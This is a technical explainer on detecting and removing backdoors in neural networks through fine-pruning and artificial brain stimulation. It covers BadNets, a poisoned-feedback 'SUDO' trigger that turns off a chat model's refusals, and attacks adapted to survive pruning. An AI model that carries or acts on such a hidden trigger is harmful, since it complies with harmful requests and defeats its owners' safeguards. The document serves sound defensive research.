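# Finding backdoors in neural networks by stimulating and pruning neurons

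## Backdoors, neurons and the two tests

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Some researchers use "trojaned" to mean the same thing as "backdoored".

Some defences work on the network's neurons, the small computing units that make it up, rather than on its answers. They are based on the idea that a few neurons cause the hidden behaviour. A defender can try to find these neurons either by looking for ones that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, or by artificially increasing neurons' activity and checking whether any one of them makes the network give the same answer whatever the input.

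### A sticker and a password

The usual example for images uses road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort pictures of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to copies of stop-sign pictures, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and mixed them into the training data. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers, and with each one the trained network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

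That attack changed the network's answer only for stop signs. Much of the later work assumes a broader attack, in which the trigger makes the network give the same answer for any image.

In a chat model, the trigger is a word or phrase, and the hidden behaviour is often the loss of a safeguard. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a malicious annotator, one of the people who rate replies to train a model on what is acceptable. The annotator adds the word "SUDO" to harmful requests and marks the harmful reply as the better one. If the attack works, the trained model still refuses harmful requests without the word, but complies with any that contain it. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) gives an example from a backdoored version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model declined a request for a hacking program and a guide to spreading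 fake news, but began to list the steps when "SUDO" was added to the end.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Their crude backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

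### How researchers score a backdoor

The target label is the class that a backdoored classifier assigns to inputs with the trigger, such as "speed limit" for the stickered stop signs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

An attacker wants both numbers high. A user who receives a model from an outside supplier will normally test it on examples held back from training, and will reject it if its accuracy is too low. In the traffic-sign experiment, where none of the held-back pictures had a sticker, the network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% on clean pictures and the three backdoored ones between 87.1% and 90.2%, so this check would have caught little.

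Scoring is harder for generative language models, because they have no fixed list of classes and therefore no target label. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, note that a backdoor in such a model controls a whole passage of generated text, while a backdoor in a classifier only changes a label. Researchers therefore have to decide which replies count as successful attacks. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts every reply that contains none of them. This rule takes little compute, but it would also count a page of nonsense as a success. Souly and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether a reply complied. They also measured how often the model behaved normally when the prompt contained a lookalike of the trigger, which shows how precisely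 the backdoor responds to the real one. Because papers define success differently, their success rates are not always comparable.

### Neurons, channels and transformers

A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is its activation. In most image classifiers the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

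activation = ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the weights and b the bias. The cut-off at zero lets a neuron output exactly zero on one input and a large value on another. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero. Over a set of clean inputs, a neuron is dormant if its average activation is at or near zero.

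Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes an activation at each position. All the activations from one filter form a channel. Strictly speaking, each position has its own neuron, but the neurons in a channel share the same weights and so detect the same pattern in different places. It therefore makes sense to treat the channel as a single unit, and when Liu and colleagues write of pruning a neuron in a convolutional layer, they mean removing one channel. The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network has 256 channels.

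Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output back in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from one token position to another. Then a feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer hidden layer, applies a function similar to ReLU, and projects the result back down. Each unit of that hidden layer is an MLP neuron. In the gated version that Li and colleagues describe as standard in current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two sums, one of which acts as a gate on the other. MLP neurons are a transformer's closest equivalent to the channels of an image classifier, though many of them respond to several unrelated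 things.

### Where the idea of backdoor neurons comes from

After showing that the attack worked, Gu and colleagues looked inside the networks. They first examined a classifier for handwritten digits whose trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner of the image. Some filters in its first layer appeared to detect only those pixels. The researchers found no such filters in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks. They suspected this was because stickers in road photographs vary in size and angle, so the network needs several layers to detect them.

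In the last convolutional layer, they did find three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons. They found these groups by averaging every channel's activation separately over clean and stickered pictures, then comparing the two maps. The network they used for this comparison output a random wrong class for pictures with the sticker.

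They then multiplied those neurons' input weights by up to 100 and retrained the final layers of the network to classify Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might do. Without amplification, the Swedish network classified 61.6% of stickered signs correctly. The figure fell to 45.1% at a factor of 20 and 30.8% at a factor of 100, so the neurons contributed to the attack rather than merely responding to the sticker. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%. Either the neurons were already somewhat active on clean signs, or they became active once their weights grew.

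This led to a hypothesis that many later defences share, which is that training on triggered examples dedicates a small number of neurons to the trigger. Two arguments make it plausible. Liu and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in backdoored face and speech recognisers, argue that a network that learns a second, secret task without getting worse at the first must have had spare neurons, which the secret task then occupies. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (short for artificial brain stimulation), argue that the poisoned training set usually contains the same picture twice, once clean with its true label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the trigger separates the two, so training turns it into a strong feature of the target label, represented by one neuron or a small set of neurons. They call a neuron compromised when its activation, within a certain range, is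 a dominant reason for the network to predict the target label. Researchers still apply the hypothesis to language models, where Li and colleagues place the backdoor in about 0.1% of the neurons.

### Two predictions

A simplified network shows what the hypothesis implies. Suppose a single neuron detects the trigger, and call its activation a. Every label k has a score, and the highest score wins. Part of the score, R(k), comes from the rest of the network, and the remainder comes from the trigger neuron through a weight u(k):

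score(k) = R(k) + u(k)·a

The network has to classify clean pictures correctly. Any activation of the trigger neuron would push the scores towards the target label t, and training on clean examples penalises that push whenever it causes a mistake. The easiest solution is a = 0, so that R alone determines the label. The first prediction is therefore that the neuron should be dormant on clean inputs.

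When the trigger is present, the activation jumps to some high value A, and the target label has to beat every other label k:

(u(t) − u(k))·A > R(k) − R(t)

The right-hand side is the lead that the ordinary content of the picture gives to label k. For an attack to work on nearly every picture, A must be large enough to overcome nearly every such lead. The inequality includes the activation that the trigger causes, but not the trigger itself. The second prediction is therefore that setting the neuron to A by hand on a clean picture should also produce the target label.

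Both predictions depend on assumptions that can fail separately. The derivation of the second assumes that one neuron produces the whole effect. If ten neurons contributed equally, raising any one of them would produce only a tenth of the effect and might not change the output. Liu and colleagues state that their scanner needs a backdoor that responds to a single neuron. It also needs a trigger that works on inputs of every class. In the stop-sign attack, the inequality has to hold only for stop signs, so the same stimulation on a picture of a warning sign might not change the output. The first prediction is even more fragile, because an attacker who knows about it can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate, as the fine-pruning experiments showed.

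Passing either test also doesn't prove that a neuron is part of a backdoor, though it is a reason to suspect it. A neuron may be dormant because it does nothing, with or without the trigger. And in a network with no backdoor, stimulating a neuron that detects wings may well raise the score for "airplane".

### Detecting, locating and removing

Papers in this field often report success at detecting, locating or removing a backdoor in wording that suggests success at all three. Detecting means deciding whether a given model has a backdoor, which is the aim of ABS. A fair evaluation has to include clean models, since a scanner that flags every model will miss no backdoors. Spotting a triggered input as it arrives is a separate task, and Liu and colleagues object that the tools for it are built on the assumption that the model is backdoored. Locating means identifying the neurons or weights that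 cause the behaviour, and the proper check is to change them and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing means lowering the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. Fine-pruning goes straight to removal by cutting low-activation neurons from whatever model it is given, so the defender never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

Finding a backdoor's trigger does not necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted trigger phrases such as "Quartz ledger:" that made small language models agree with a user's wrong answers. Using a statistic computed from the changes in the early layers' weights, Khilar identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases without running the suspect model. Yet when Khilar reset every weight used in the statistic to its original value, the attack still succeeded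 97% of the time, so the behaviour did not depend on the changes to those weights. A backdoor can also be weakened without being located. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a model from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text, and the attack success rate slowly fell.

### What the defender has to work with

The tests assume a defender who has the model's weights and some clean inputs, but not the trigger or the poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues require as few as one clean example per label, while fine-pruning uses a full validation set. In the strictest version of the setting, the attacker controlled all of training and may even have set weights by hand.

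This leaves the defender unable to measure the attack success rate, and so unable to tell when a repair has worked. The defender also can't find the backdoor neurons as Gu and colleagues did, by comparing activations on pictures with and without the sticker they had chosen, because the defender has only clean pictures. Searching for dormant neurons tries to find the backdoor using those clean pictures alone, while stimulation sets activations directly to the values that the unknown trigger would have caused.

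## Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Liu and colleagues based a defence called fine-pruning on the first prediction, that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. The defender first prunes the quietest neurons by setting their output to zero, then fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean data. Engineers already pruned networks to reduce the computation they needed, and had found that they could remove a large share of neurons with little loss of accuracy.

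### The pruning procedure

The defender starts with a validation set of clean, labelled inputs that the attacker has never had access to. They run these inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in one layer. They then remove the neurons one at a time, from the lowest average activation up, and measure accuracy on the validation set after each removal. They stop when accuracy falls below a preset limit. This requires no training, so it takes little more computation than running the network.

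Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. They reasoned that fewer neurons are active for each feature in later layers, so removing one there changes the network's behaviour more.

In a hypothetical example, a defender prunes a layer with five neurons. Before pruning, the network has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 99%. The defender will accept a drop in clean accuracy of up to four percentage points.

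| Neuron | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Order of removal | Clean accuracy after removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | First | 95% | 99% |
| D | 0.1 | 5.0 | Second | 95% | 2% |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | Third | 90% | 2% |
| E | 1.7 | 1.6 | Kept | – | – |
| A | 2.4 | 2.3 | Kept | – | – |

Neuron B is inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing it has no effect. Neuron D is almost inactive on clean inputs but very active on triggered ones, so removing it disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Neuron C helps classify clean inputs, so removing it lowers accuracy below the 91% limit, and the defender stops pruning.

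Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in real networks. Pruning first removed neurons that were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, then neurons active only on triggered inputs, and finally neurons active on clean inputs. A defender without triggered inputs cannot see where the second phase ends, because clean accuracy stays flat through the first two. The defender therefore keeps pruning until clean accuracy starts to drop, hoping that all the backdoor neurons have been removed by then.

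### Three backdoored networks

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on copies of three published attacks.

The first was a face recogniser for 1,283 people. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone who wore them as one chosen person. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 people in the training data and relabelled those images as the chosen person.

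The second network recognised spoken digits. Its trigger was a noise pattern that made the network output the next digit up, such as "four" for a spoken "three". This attack was the weakest of the three and succeeded on 77% of recordings that contained the trigger.

The third was the traffic-sign network, in the version whose sticker causes a random wrong answer. Because this attack has no target label, Liu and colleagues scored it by the accuracy it destroys:

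ASR = 1 − (accuracy on stickered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs)

Even a network without a backdoor scores above zero on this measure, because a sticker can cover part of a sign. Gu and colleagues' network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones, so the formula gives an "attack success" of about 9%.

In all three networks, pruning disabled the attack abruptly after the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. Earlier pruning had little effect on the attack, so most of the neurons that the defender removes are unrelated to the backdoor.

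Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about four percentage points. By then, the attack success rate had fallen to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign rate was still well above the 9% expected from a network without a backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place

A defender with more computing power could skip the pruning and fine-tune the network on clean data. This is much faster than training from scratch. On AlexNet, the network used for speech, fine-tuning took less than an hour, while full training can take more than six days. But fine-tuning may leave dormant neurons unchanged.

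The simplified network from the previous section shows why. Its trigger neuron has the activation a = ReLU(w·x + b) and contributes to the score of each label k through a weight u(k). Training adjusts every weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error L. For the weights that lead out of the neuron and into it, the gradients are:

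∂L/∂u(k) = ∂L/∂score(k) · a

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

If a backdoor neuron outputs zero on every clean input, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are zero on those inputs too. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore doesn't change the weights that detect the trigger or those that act on it. Pruning solves this problem because the defender removes these inactive neurons first. Fine-tuning afterwards recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

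The table lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The pruning-only results are for networks at the stopping point, where clean accuracy was about four points below its original level.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone (ASR only) | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 0% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% / 77.0% | 13% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
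| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 35% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning alone cut the speech attack's success rate by less than half and barely reduced the traffic-sign attack's, while fine-pruning reduced both sharply. The face network doesn't fit, because it also had dormant backdoor neurons, yet fine-tuning alone removed its backdoor completely. The gradient argument holds strictly only for neurons that are at zero on every clean input, and an average near zero doesn't guarantee that. Fine-tuning also changes the layers before and after a dormant neuron, which can change its inputs and how much its output affects the network's prediction.

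### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to pruning. It worked against the attacks they reproduced because those attacks happened to put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs do not activate. But they found that an attacker who controls training can make clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

In the five-neuron example, suppose neuron A now has an average activation of 2.4 on clean inputs and 7.0 on triggered ones, and that B and D are idle on both. The backdoor now depends on how strongly A is active, rather than on whether D is active at all. A ReLU neuron can take any value from zero upwards, so A can respond to both clean features and the trigger. The defender would still remove B, D and C, in that order, and the attack would survive. A is the most active neuron on clean inputs, so the defender would remove it last,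 after ruining the network's performance on those inputs. Liu and colleagues add that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate.

They built such a version of each of the three networks. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered faces, and both kinds of face activated the same remaining neurons. The dormant neurons served as decoys for the pruning procedure. Without pruning, the attacks were about as effective as before, although success on traffic signs fell from 99% to 90%.

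Pruning alone then failed on all three networks. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack stopped working. On the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to the earlier 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. On the traffic sign network, accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high.

The second stage of fine-pruning, fine-tuning, counters backdoors that share neurons with the network's ordinary work. Clean inputs activate these neurons, so a is above zero, the gradients are not zero as they are for dormant neurons, and fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. The attacker must therefore use either quiet neurons, which pruning removes, or active ones, which fine-tuning alters.

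Against these attacks, fine-pruning reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 0% for faces and from 78.0% to 0% for speech, with clean accuracies of 97.7% and 98.6%. For traffic signs, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 36.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.4%. Most of the reduction for faces and traffic signs came from fine-tuning, which brought the face attack to 0% and the traffic-sign attack to 41.9% without any pruning. Pruning before fine-tuning made a large difference only for speech, where fine-tuning alone left the attack at 52.0%.

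Liu and colleagues argue that pruning is still needed because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would go back to the original attack and hide in dormant neurons. Their traffic-sign results support this argument, since fine-tuning alone left the original attack with a 92.1% success rate and the adapted one with 41.9%. Their speech results show the opposite pattern, with 43.5% for the original attack and 52.0% for the adapted one. Fine-pruning was the better defence against both attacks on both tasks, so the recommendation stands even though the argument for it is not quite right.

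The reply has a weakness, because a gradient above zero means only that the weights will change, not that the change will remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training from a starting point that the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a starting point from which training on clean data settles nearby with the backdoor intact, and they have no proof that this is impossible. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, since in the extreme case fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is enough.

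Garg, one of the designers of fine-pruning, later co-wrote *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020). They observed that attackers had circumvented most backdoor defences soon after publication. One common failing they identified was that designers rely on assumptions about the backdoored network without checking whether an attacker could easily break them.

### The cost in clean accuracy

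Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, objected that pruning can do too much damage. When they applied fine-pruning to a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign, its performance fell rapidly. They do not say how far it fell or how many neurons they removed, so their result is hard to compare with the losses of a few points that Liu and colleagues reported.

Their network may suffer more because it has less capacity to spare. It has 128 channels in its last convolutional layer and must separate 43 classes, whereas the American traffic-sign network has 256 channels and three classes. Ranking neurons by average activation can also mislead when there are many classes. A neuron that reaches an activation of 5 for one of 43 equally common classes, and is silent for the rest, averages only about 0.12. The defender would remove it early, although the network may need it to recognise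 that class.

The figures Wang and colleagues give are for their own pruning method, which ranks neurons differently. They first use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a small pattern that makes the network give every clean picture the same label. They then compare each neuron's activation with and without this reconstructed trigger, and prune the neurons with the largest difference. The reconstructed trigger lets them estimate the triggered activations, which a defender using fine-pruning doesn't have.

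On the German traffic signs, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06%. On a face recogniser for 1,283 people, pruning the same layer lowered clean accuracy much more, from 97.55% to 81.4%, by the time attack success fell to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this larger loss to the layer's small size. It has only 160 neurons, so they argue that ordinary and backdoor neurons are heavily mixed.

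They got better results from the last convolutional layer. Across four networks with backdoors planted by poisoned training data, including both of these, they had to remove at most 8% of the layer's neurons to bring attack success below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of the last convolutional layer before their attacks failed. The comparison isn't controlled, because the triggers and most of the networks differ, but it suggests that a defender without an estimate of the trigger prunes many neurons unnecessarily.

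Wang and colleagues also found that the 1% of neurons with the largest gap in the second-to-last layer were enough to run the attack when they switched off all the others. But removing that 1% did not stop the attack, because lower-ranked neurons could also trigger it. A defender who finds a set of neurons that can produce the backdoor may therefore not have found all of them.

Their experiments also cast doubt on fine-tuning. They trained the four poisoned networks for one more pass over clean data, usually a tenth of the original training set, and the attack success rate stayed above 93% in each. One of the four was the face recogniser, which used the same dataset and type of network as the one Liu and colleagues had cleaned completely by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had used sunglasses as the trigger instead of a white square, and had trained until the network stopped improving. Either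 difference might explain the different results.

### Results on later attacks

Researchers have since used fine-pruning as a standard baseline for new defences. Many of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and an 18-layer network called PreAct-ResNet18. Results vary widely between attacks, as four examples show. The first three come from *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) and the fourth from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023).

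| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed visible patch) | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% |
| SIG (a faint pattern over the whole picture) | 98.27% | 2.37% | 26.20% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each picture) | 98.35% | 65.85% | 10.95% |

After fine-pruning, clean accuracy was between 89% and just over 94%, and never more than 0.1 percentage points below that of the undefended network. The method therefore does not always cause the damage that Wang and colleagues saw, at least when fine-tuning follows the pruning.

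The attack success rates are harder to reconcile with the original account. Pruning before fine-tuning worked clearly better than fine-tuning alone against the last two attacks, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but clearly worse against the first two, including the simple patch attack whose dormant neurons inspired the defence. Pruning should not make the defence worse if it removes only backdoor neurons and idle ones. The two defences may have used different training settings, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of pruning, but it still shows that fine-pruning is unreliable even against the oldest attack.

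Surprisingly, poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied the poisoned share of the CIFAR-10 training set from 0.1% to 10%. As the share increased, the attack success rate that remained after fine-tuning or fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply.

To find out why, they fine-tuned two networks backdoored by an attack in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. One had been trained with 5% poison and the other with 10%. Fine-tuning changed the neurons' response to triggered pictures much more in the network with 10% poison. That network classified 92% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly, while the one with 5% poison already managed 99%. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights little when a network already fits the clean data. This is consistent with the gradient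 formula above, in which the term ∂L/∂score(k) shrinks towards zero as the error disappears, so the weights barely move even when the neuron is active. An attacker who uses little poison and trains the network well on clean data may therefore weaken the second stage of fine-pruning without any special technique.

These results may also overstate how well the defence works. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of them on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on smaller datasets.

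### Dormancy is not evidence of a backdoor

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by how active they are on clean inputs, and every network has neurons at the low end of that ranking. Earlier work on pruning for efficiency had found many removable neurons in networks that nobody had attacked. If a defender ran the procedure on a network without a backdoor, clean accuracy would stay flat while the idle neurons were removed and then fall, much as it does in a backdoored network.

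Counting the dormant neurons does not help the defender detect a backdoor either. In the adapted face network, 84% of the neurons were dormant, and none of them had a part in the backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that these neurons would have the same weights and also be dormant in an honestly trained network, so inspecting them gives the defender no reason to suspect the model.

Wang and colleagues describe fine-pruning as a defence that assumes the model is already known to be infected. A defender could apply it to every model as a precaution, since it never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points in the original experiments. But fine-pruning cannot show whether a particular model has a backdoor, because idle neurons and backdoor neurons are equally inactive on clean inputs.

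## How artificial brain stimulation finds suspect neurons

Artificial brain stimulation, or ABS, is meant to show whether a model has a backdoor, which fine-pruning cannot do. It relies on the prediction that setting a backdoor neuron to the right activation makes the model output the target label even on a clean picture.

Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that designed fine-pruning, named artificial brain stimulation (ABS) after electrical brain stimulation. In that technique, which dates from the nineteenth century, researchers apply currents of varying strength to chosen neurons and observe the reaction. With ABS, the defender changes the activation of one artificial neuron at a time and records how the score of each label changes. A neuron becomes a suspect if changing its activation strongly raises the score of a single label. The defender then checks each suspect by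 trying to reconstruct a trigger that activates it.

### Why a clean picture can expose the backdoor

The method rests on two observations. The first is that a successful backdoor needs compromised neurons, as argued in the first section. The second is that the region of inputs a backdoored network assigns to the target label must cut across the whole space of possible inputs, because the trigger works on any picture. Pictures of an ordinary class, by contrast, resemble each other, so they probably occupy a few local regions of that space.

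Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons in the same layer, α and β. They plot the target label's score as a height above a plane, with the two neurons' activations as axes. Before the attack, the high scores form a hill that covers only certain combinations of α and β. After the attack, there is a sharp ridge where α is about 70 that extends across every value of β.

A clean picture corresponds to one point on this plane, such as α = 20 and β = 0. If the defender leaves β at 0 and increases α, they reach the ridge at α = 70. They would also reach it from any other starting point, so any clean picture should work.

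This argument has a gap. A trigger changes many neurons at once, while the defender changes only α, which may produce a combination of activations that no real picture causes. A trigger that works on every picture does not guarantee a straight ridge along β's axis, because α must also be able to produce the backdoor's effect on its own.

### The neuron stimulation function

The defender runs a clean picture through the network and records every activation. They then choose a neuron, replace its activation with a variable x, and hold the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values. Finally, they recompute the later layers for different values of x. The neuron stimulation function Z_i(x) is the score of label i as a function of x.

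Each combination of neuron, label and picture has its own function. With ten labels and one picture per label, the defender gets 100 functions for every neuron.

Here is an invented function for the target label, chosen to match the values that Liu and colleagues use in their illustration, where the score rises from 0.1 to 1.2 as α goes from 20 to 70:

Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.055·ReLU(x − 50) − 0.11·ReLU(x − 70)

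| x | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z(x) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

On the clean picture, the neuron's activation is 20 and the target label scores 0.1, so the network outputs another label. The target label's score stays at 0.1 until x passes 50, then rises by 0.055 per unit of x and peaks at 1.2 when x = 70. If every other label scores less than 1.2 at that point, the network outputs the target label.

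Above 70, the second ReLU term is also active, and the slope becomes 0.055 − 0.11 = −0.055. The score falls back to 0.1 at x = 90 and reaches −3.2 at x = 150. A defender who tested the neuron only at one very high activation would miss the backdoor, so they need to test a range of values.

### Why the function consists of straight segments

In a ReLU network, a stimulation function is piecewise linear, which means that its graph consists of straight segments joined end to end. To see why, take a neuron in the layer after the stimulated one. Its activation is

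f(x) = ReLU(w·x + c)

where w is the weight from the stimulated neuron, and c combines the bias with the contributions of all the other neurons, which the defender holds fixed. If w is not zero, the graph of f is flat at zero on one side of x = −c/w and a sloping line on the other. Liu and colleagues call this value of x a turn point. The example above has two such neurons, both with w = 1. One has c = −50 and the other c = −70, so their turn points are 50 and 70.

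The label's score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. Between neighbouring turn points, every term is a straight line, so the score is too.

A further layer can add more turn points. Suppose that Z(x) is not a final score but part of the input to another neuron, whose activation is

g(x) = ReLU(Z(x) − 0.65)

This neuron outputs zero until x = 60, rises to 0.55 at x = 70, and returns to zero at x = 80. Its ReLU creates new turn points at 60 and 80. Within each existing segment, the input to the new ReLU is a straight line, which can cross zero at most once. Each neuron therefore adds at most one turn point per segment. Repeating this argument layer by layer shows that every label's score is a continuous, piecewise linear function of x.

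The result also covers the other parts of a typical image classifier. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They also list max pooling, which keeps the largest of several activations, as piecewise linear. Some networks add a layer's output to that of an earlier layer, and the sum of two piecewise linear functions is also piecewise linear. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, so the defender has to use the scores from before that step.

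### The cost of an exact calculation

A defender could find all the turn points by working through the network one layer at a time. In the worst case, this takes far too long. Suppose that k layers follow the stimulated neuron and that each has N neurons. The first of these layers can create N turn points, which divide the range of x into N + 1 segments. In the next layer, each of the N neurons can add a turn point inside every segment, which gives up to (N + 1)² segments. After k layers, the maximum is

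(N + 1)^k segments, so the cost is O(N^k)

With 100 neurons per layer, that is 101 segments after one layer, 10,201 after two and 1,030,301 after three.

Real networks have far fewer segments. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a network built to produce a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. Adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth. They also prove that in networks with random weights, the average number of segments along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons.

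They then trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the segments exactly. The count started close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, that would mean about 200 segments, compared with a worst case of 274,625.

Their lines run through the space of input pictures, while a stimulation function follows a line through the space of one layer's activations. But those activations are the input to the rest of the network, so similar counts are plausible. Their networks were small and fully connected, and none had a backdoor.

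Liu and colleagues also found far fewer turn points in practice than the worst case allows. But their exact program still took hours to scan a complex network such as ResNet, a deep image classifier, which they considered too slow for a practical scanner.

### Sampling the function instead

ABS therefore estimates each function from samples. The defender sets the neuron to a chosen value, runs only the layers after it, and records the scores. The functions are continuous, so a score cannot jump between samples, but it can still rise and fall between them.

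The defender first has to decide where to stop sampling. A ReLU activation cannot be negative, so the lower limit is 0, but there is no fixed upper limit. Sampling starts at the activation the clean picture produced and proceeds in both directions. Beyond the last turn point, every function is a straight line. When all the labels' slopes have stayed constant for several samples on the upper side, the defender increases the spacing exponentially to confirm that they remain constant, and then stops. On the lower side, the defender checks a fixed number of evenly spaced samples down to 0.

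A narrow peak can fit between two samples, so if three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line, the defender takes more samples between them. Liu and colleagues allow small differences in slope, which saves time but could miss a small bend.

This check can fail when a peak begins and ends between samples. Suppose the example function had an extra term, 0.055·ReLU(x − 90), which keeps the score at 0.1 for every x above 90. The scores at x = 10, 50, 90 and 130 would all be 0.1, so the defender would see a flat line.

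To reduce this risk, ABS samples different labels' functions at different values of x. Labels often depend on the same later neurons, so their functions tend to bend in the same places. Suppose a second label's score dips from 0.9 at x = 50 to 0.5 at x = 70 and returns to 0.9 by x = 90. Sampling it at x = 30, 70 and 110 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, which do not lie on a line. The defender therefore takes more samples in this range, and these also reveal the target label's peak. ABS can still miss a peak narrow enough to fall between the sample points of every label.

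Sampling replaces the exponential worst case with a simple product:

number of partial runs = neurons × pictures × samples per neuron

For example, testing a network of 10,000 neurons on ten pictures, with 50 samples per neuron for each picture, takes five million partial runs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also describes the computation required as proportional to the total number of neurons.

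That number can be large, because Liu and colleagues count every position in every channel as a neuron when they convert a convolutional layer into a fully connected one for the exact analysis. Fine-pruning treats a whole channel as one unit. Under Liu and colleagues' count, a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 neurons. In their experiments, the stimulation step took from 35 seconds for a small network with ten labels to five hours for a face recogniser with 2,622 labels.

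### Choosing the suspects

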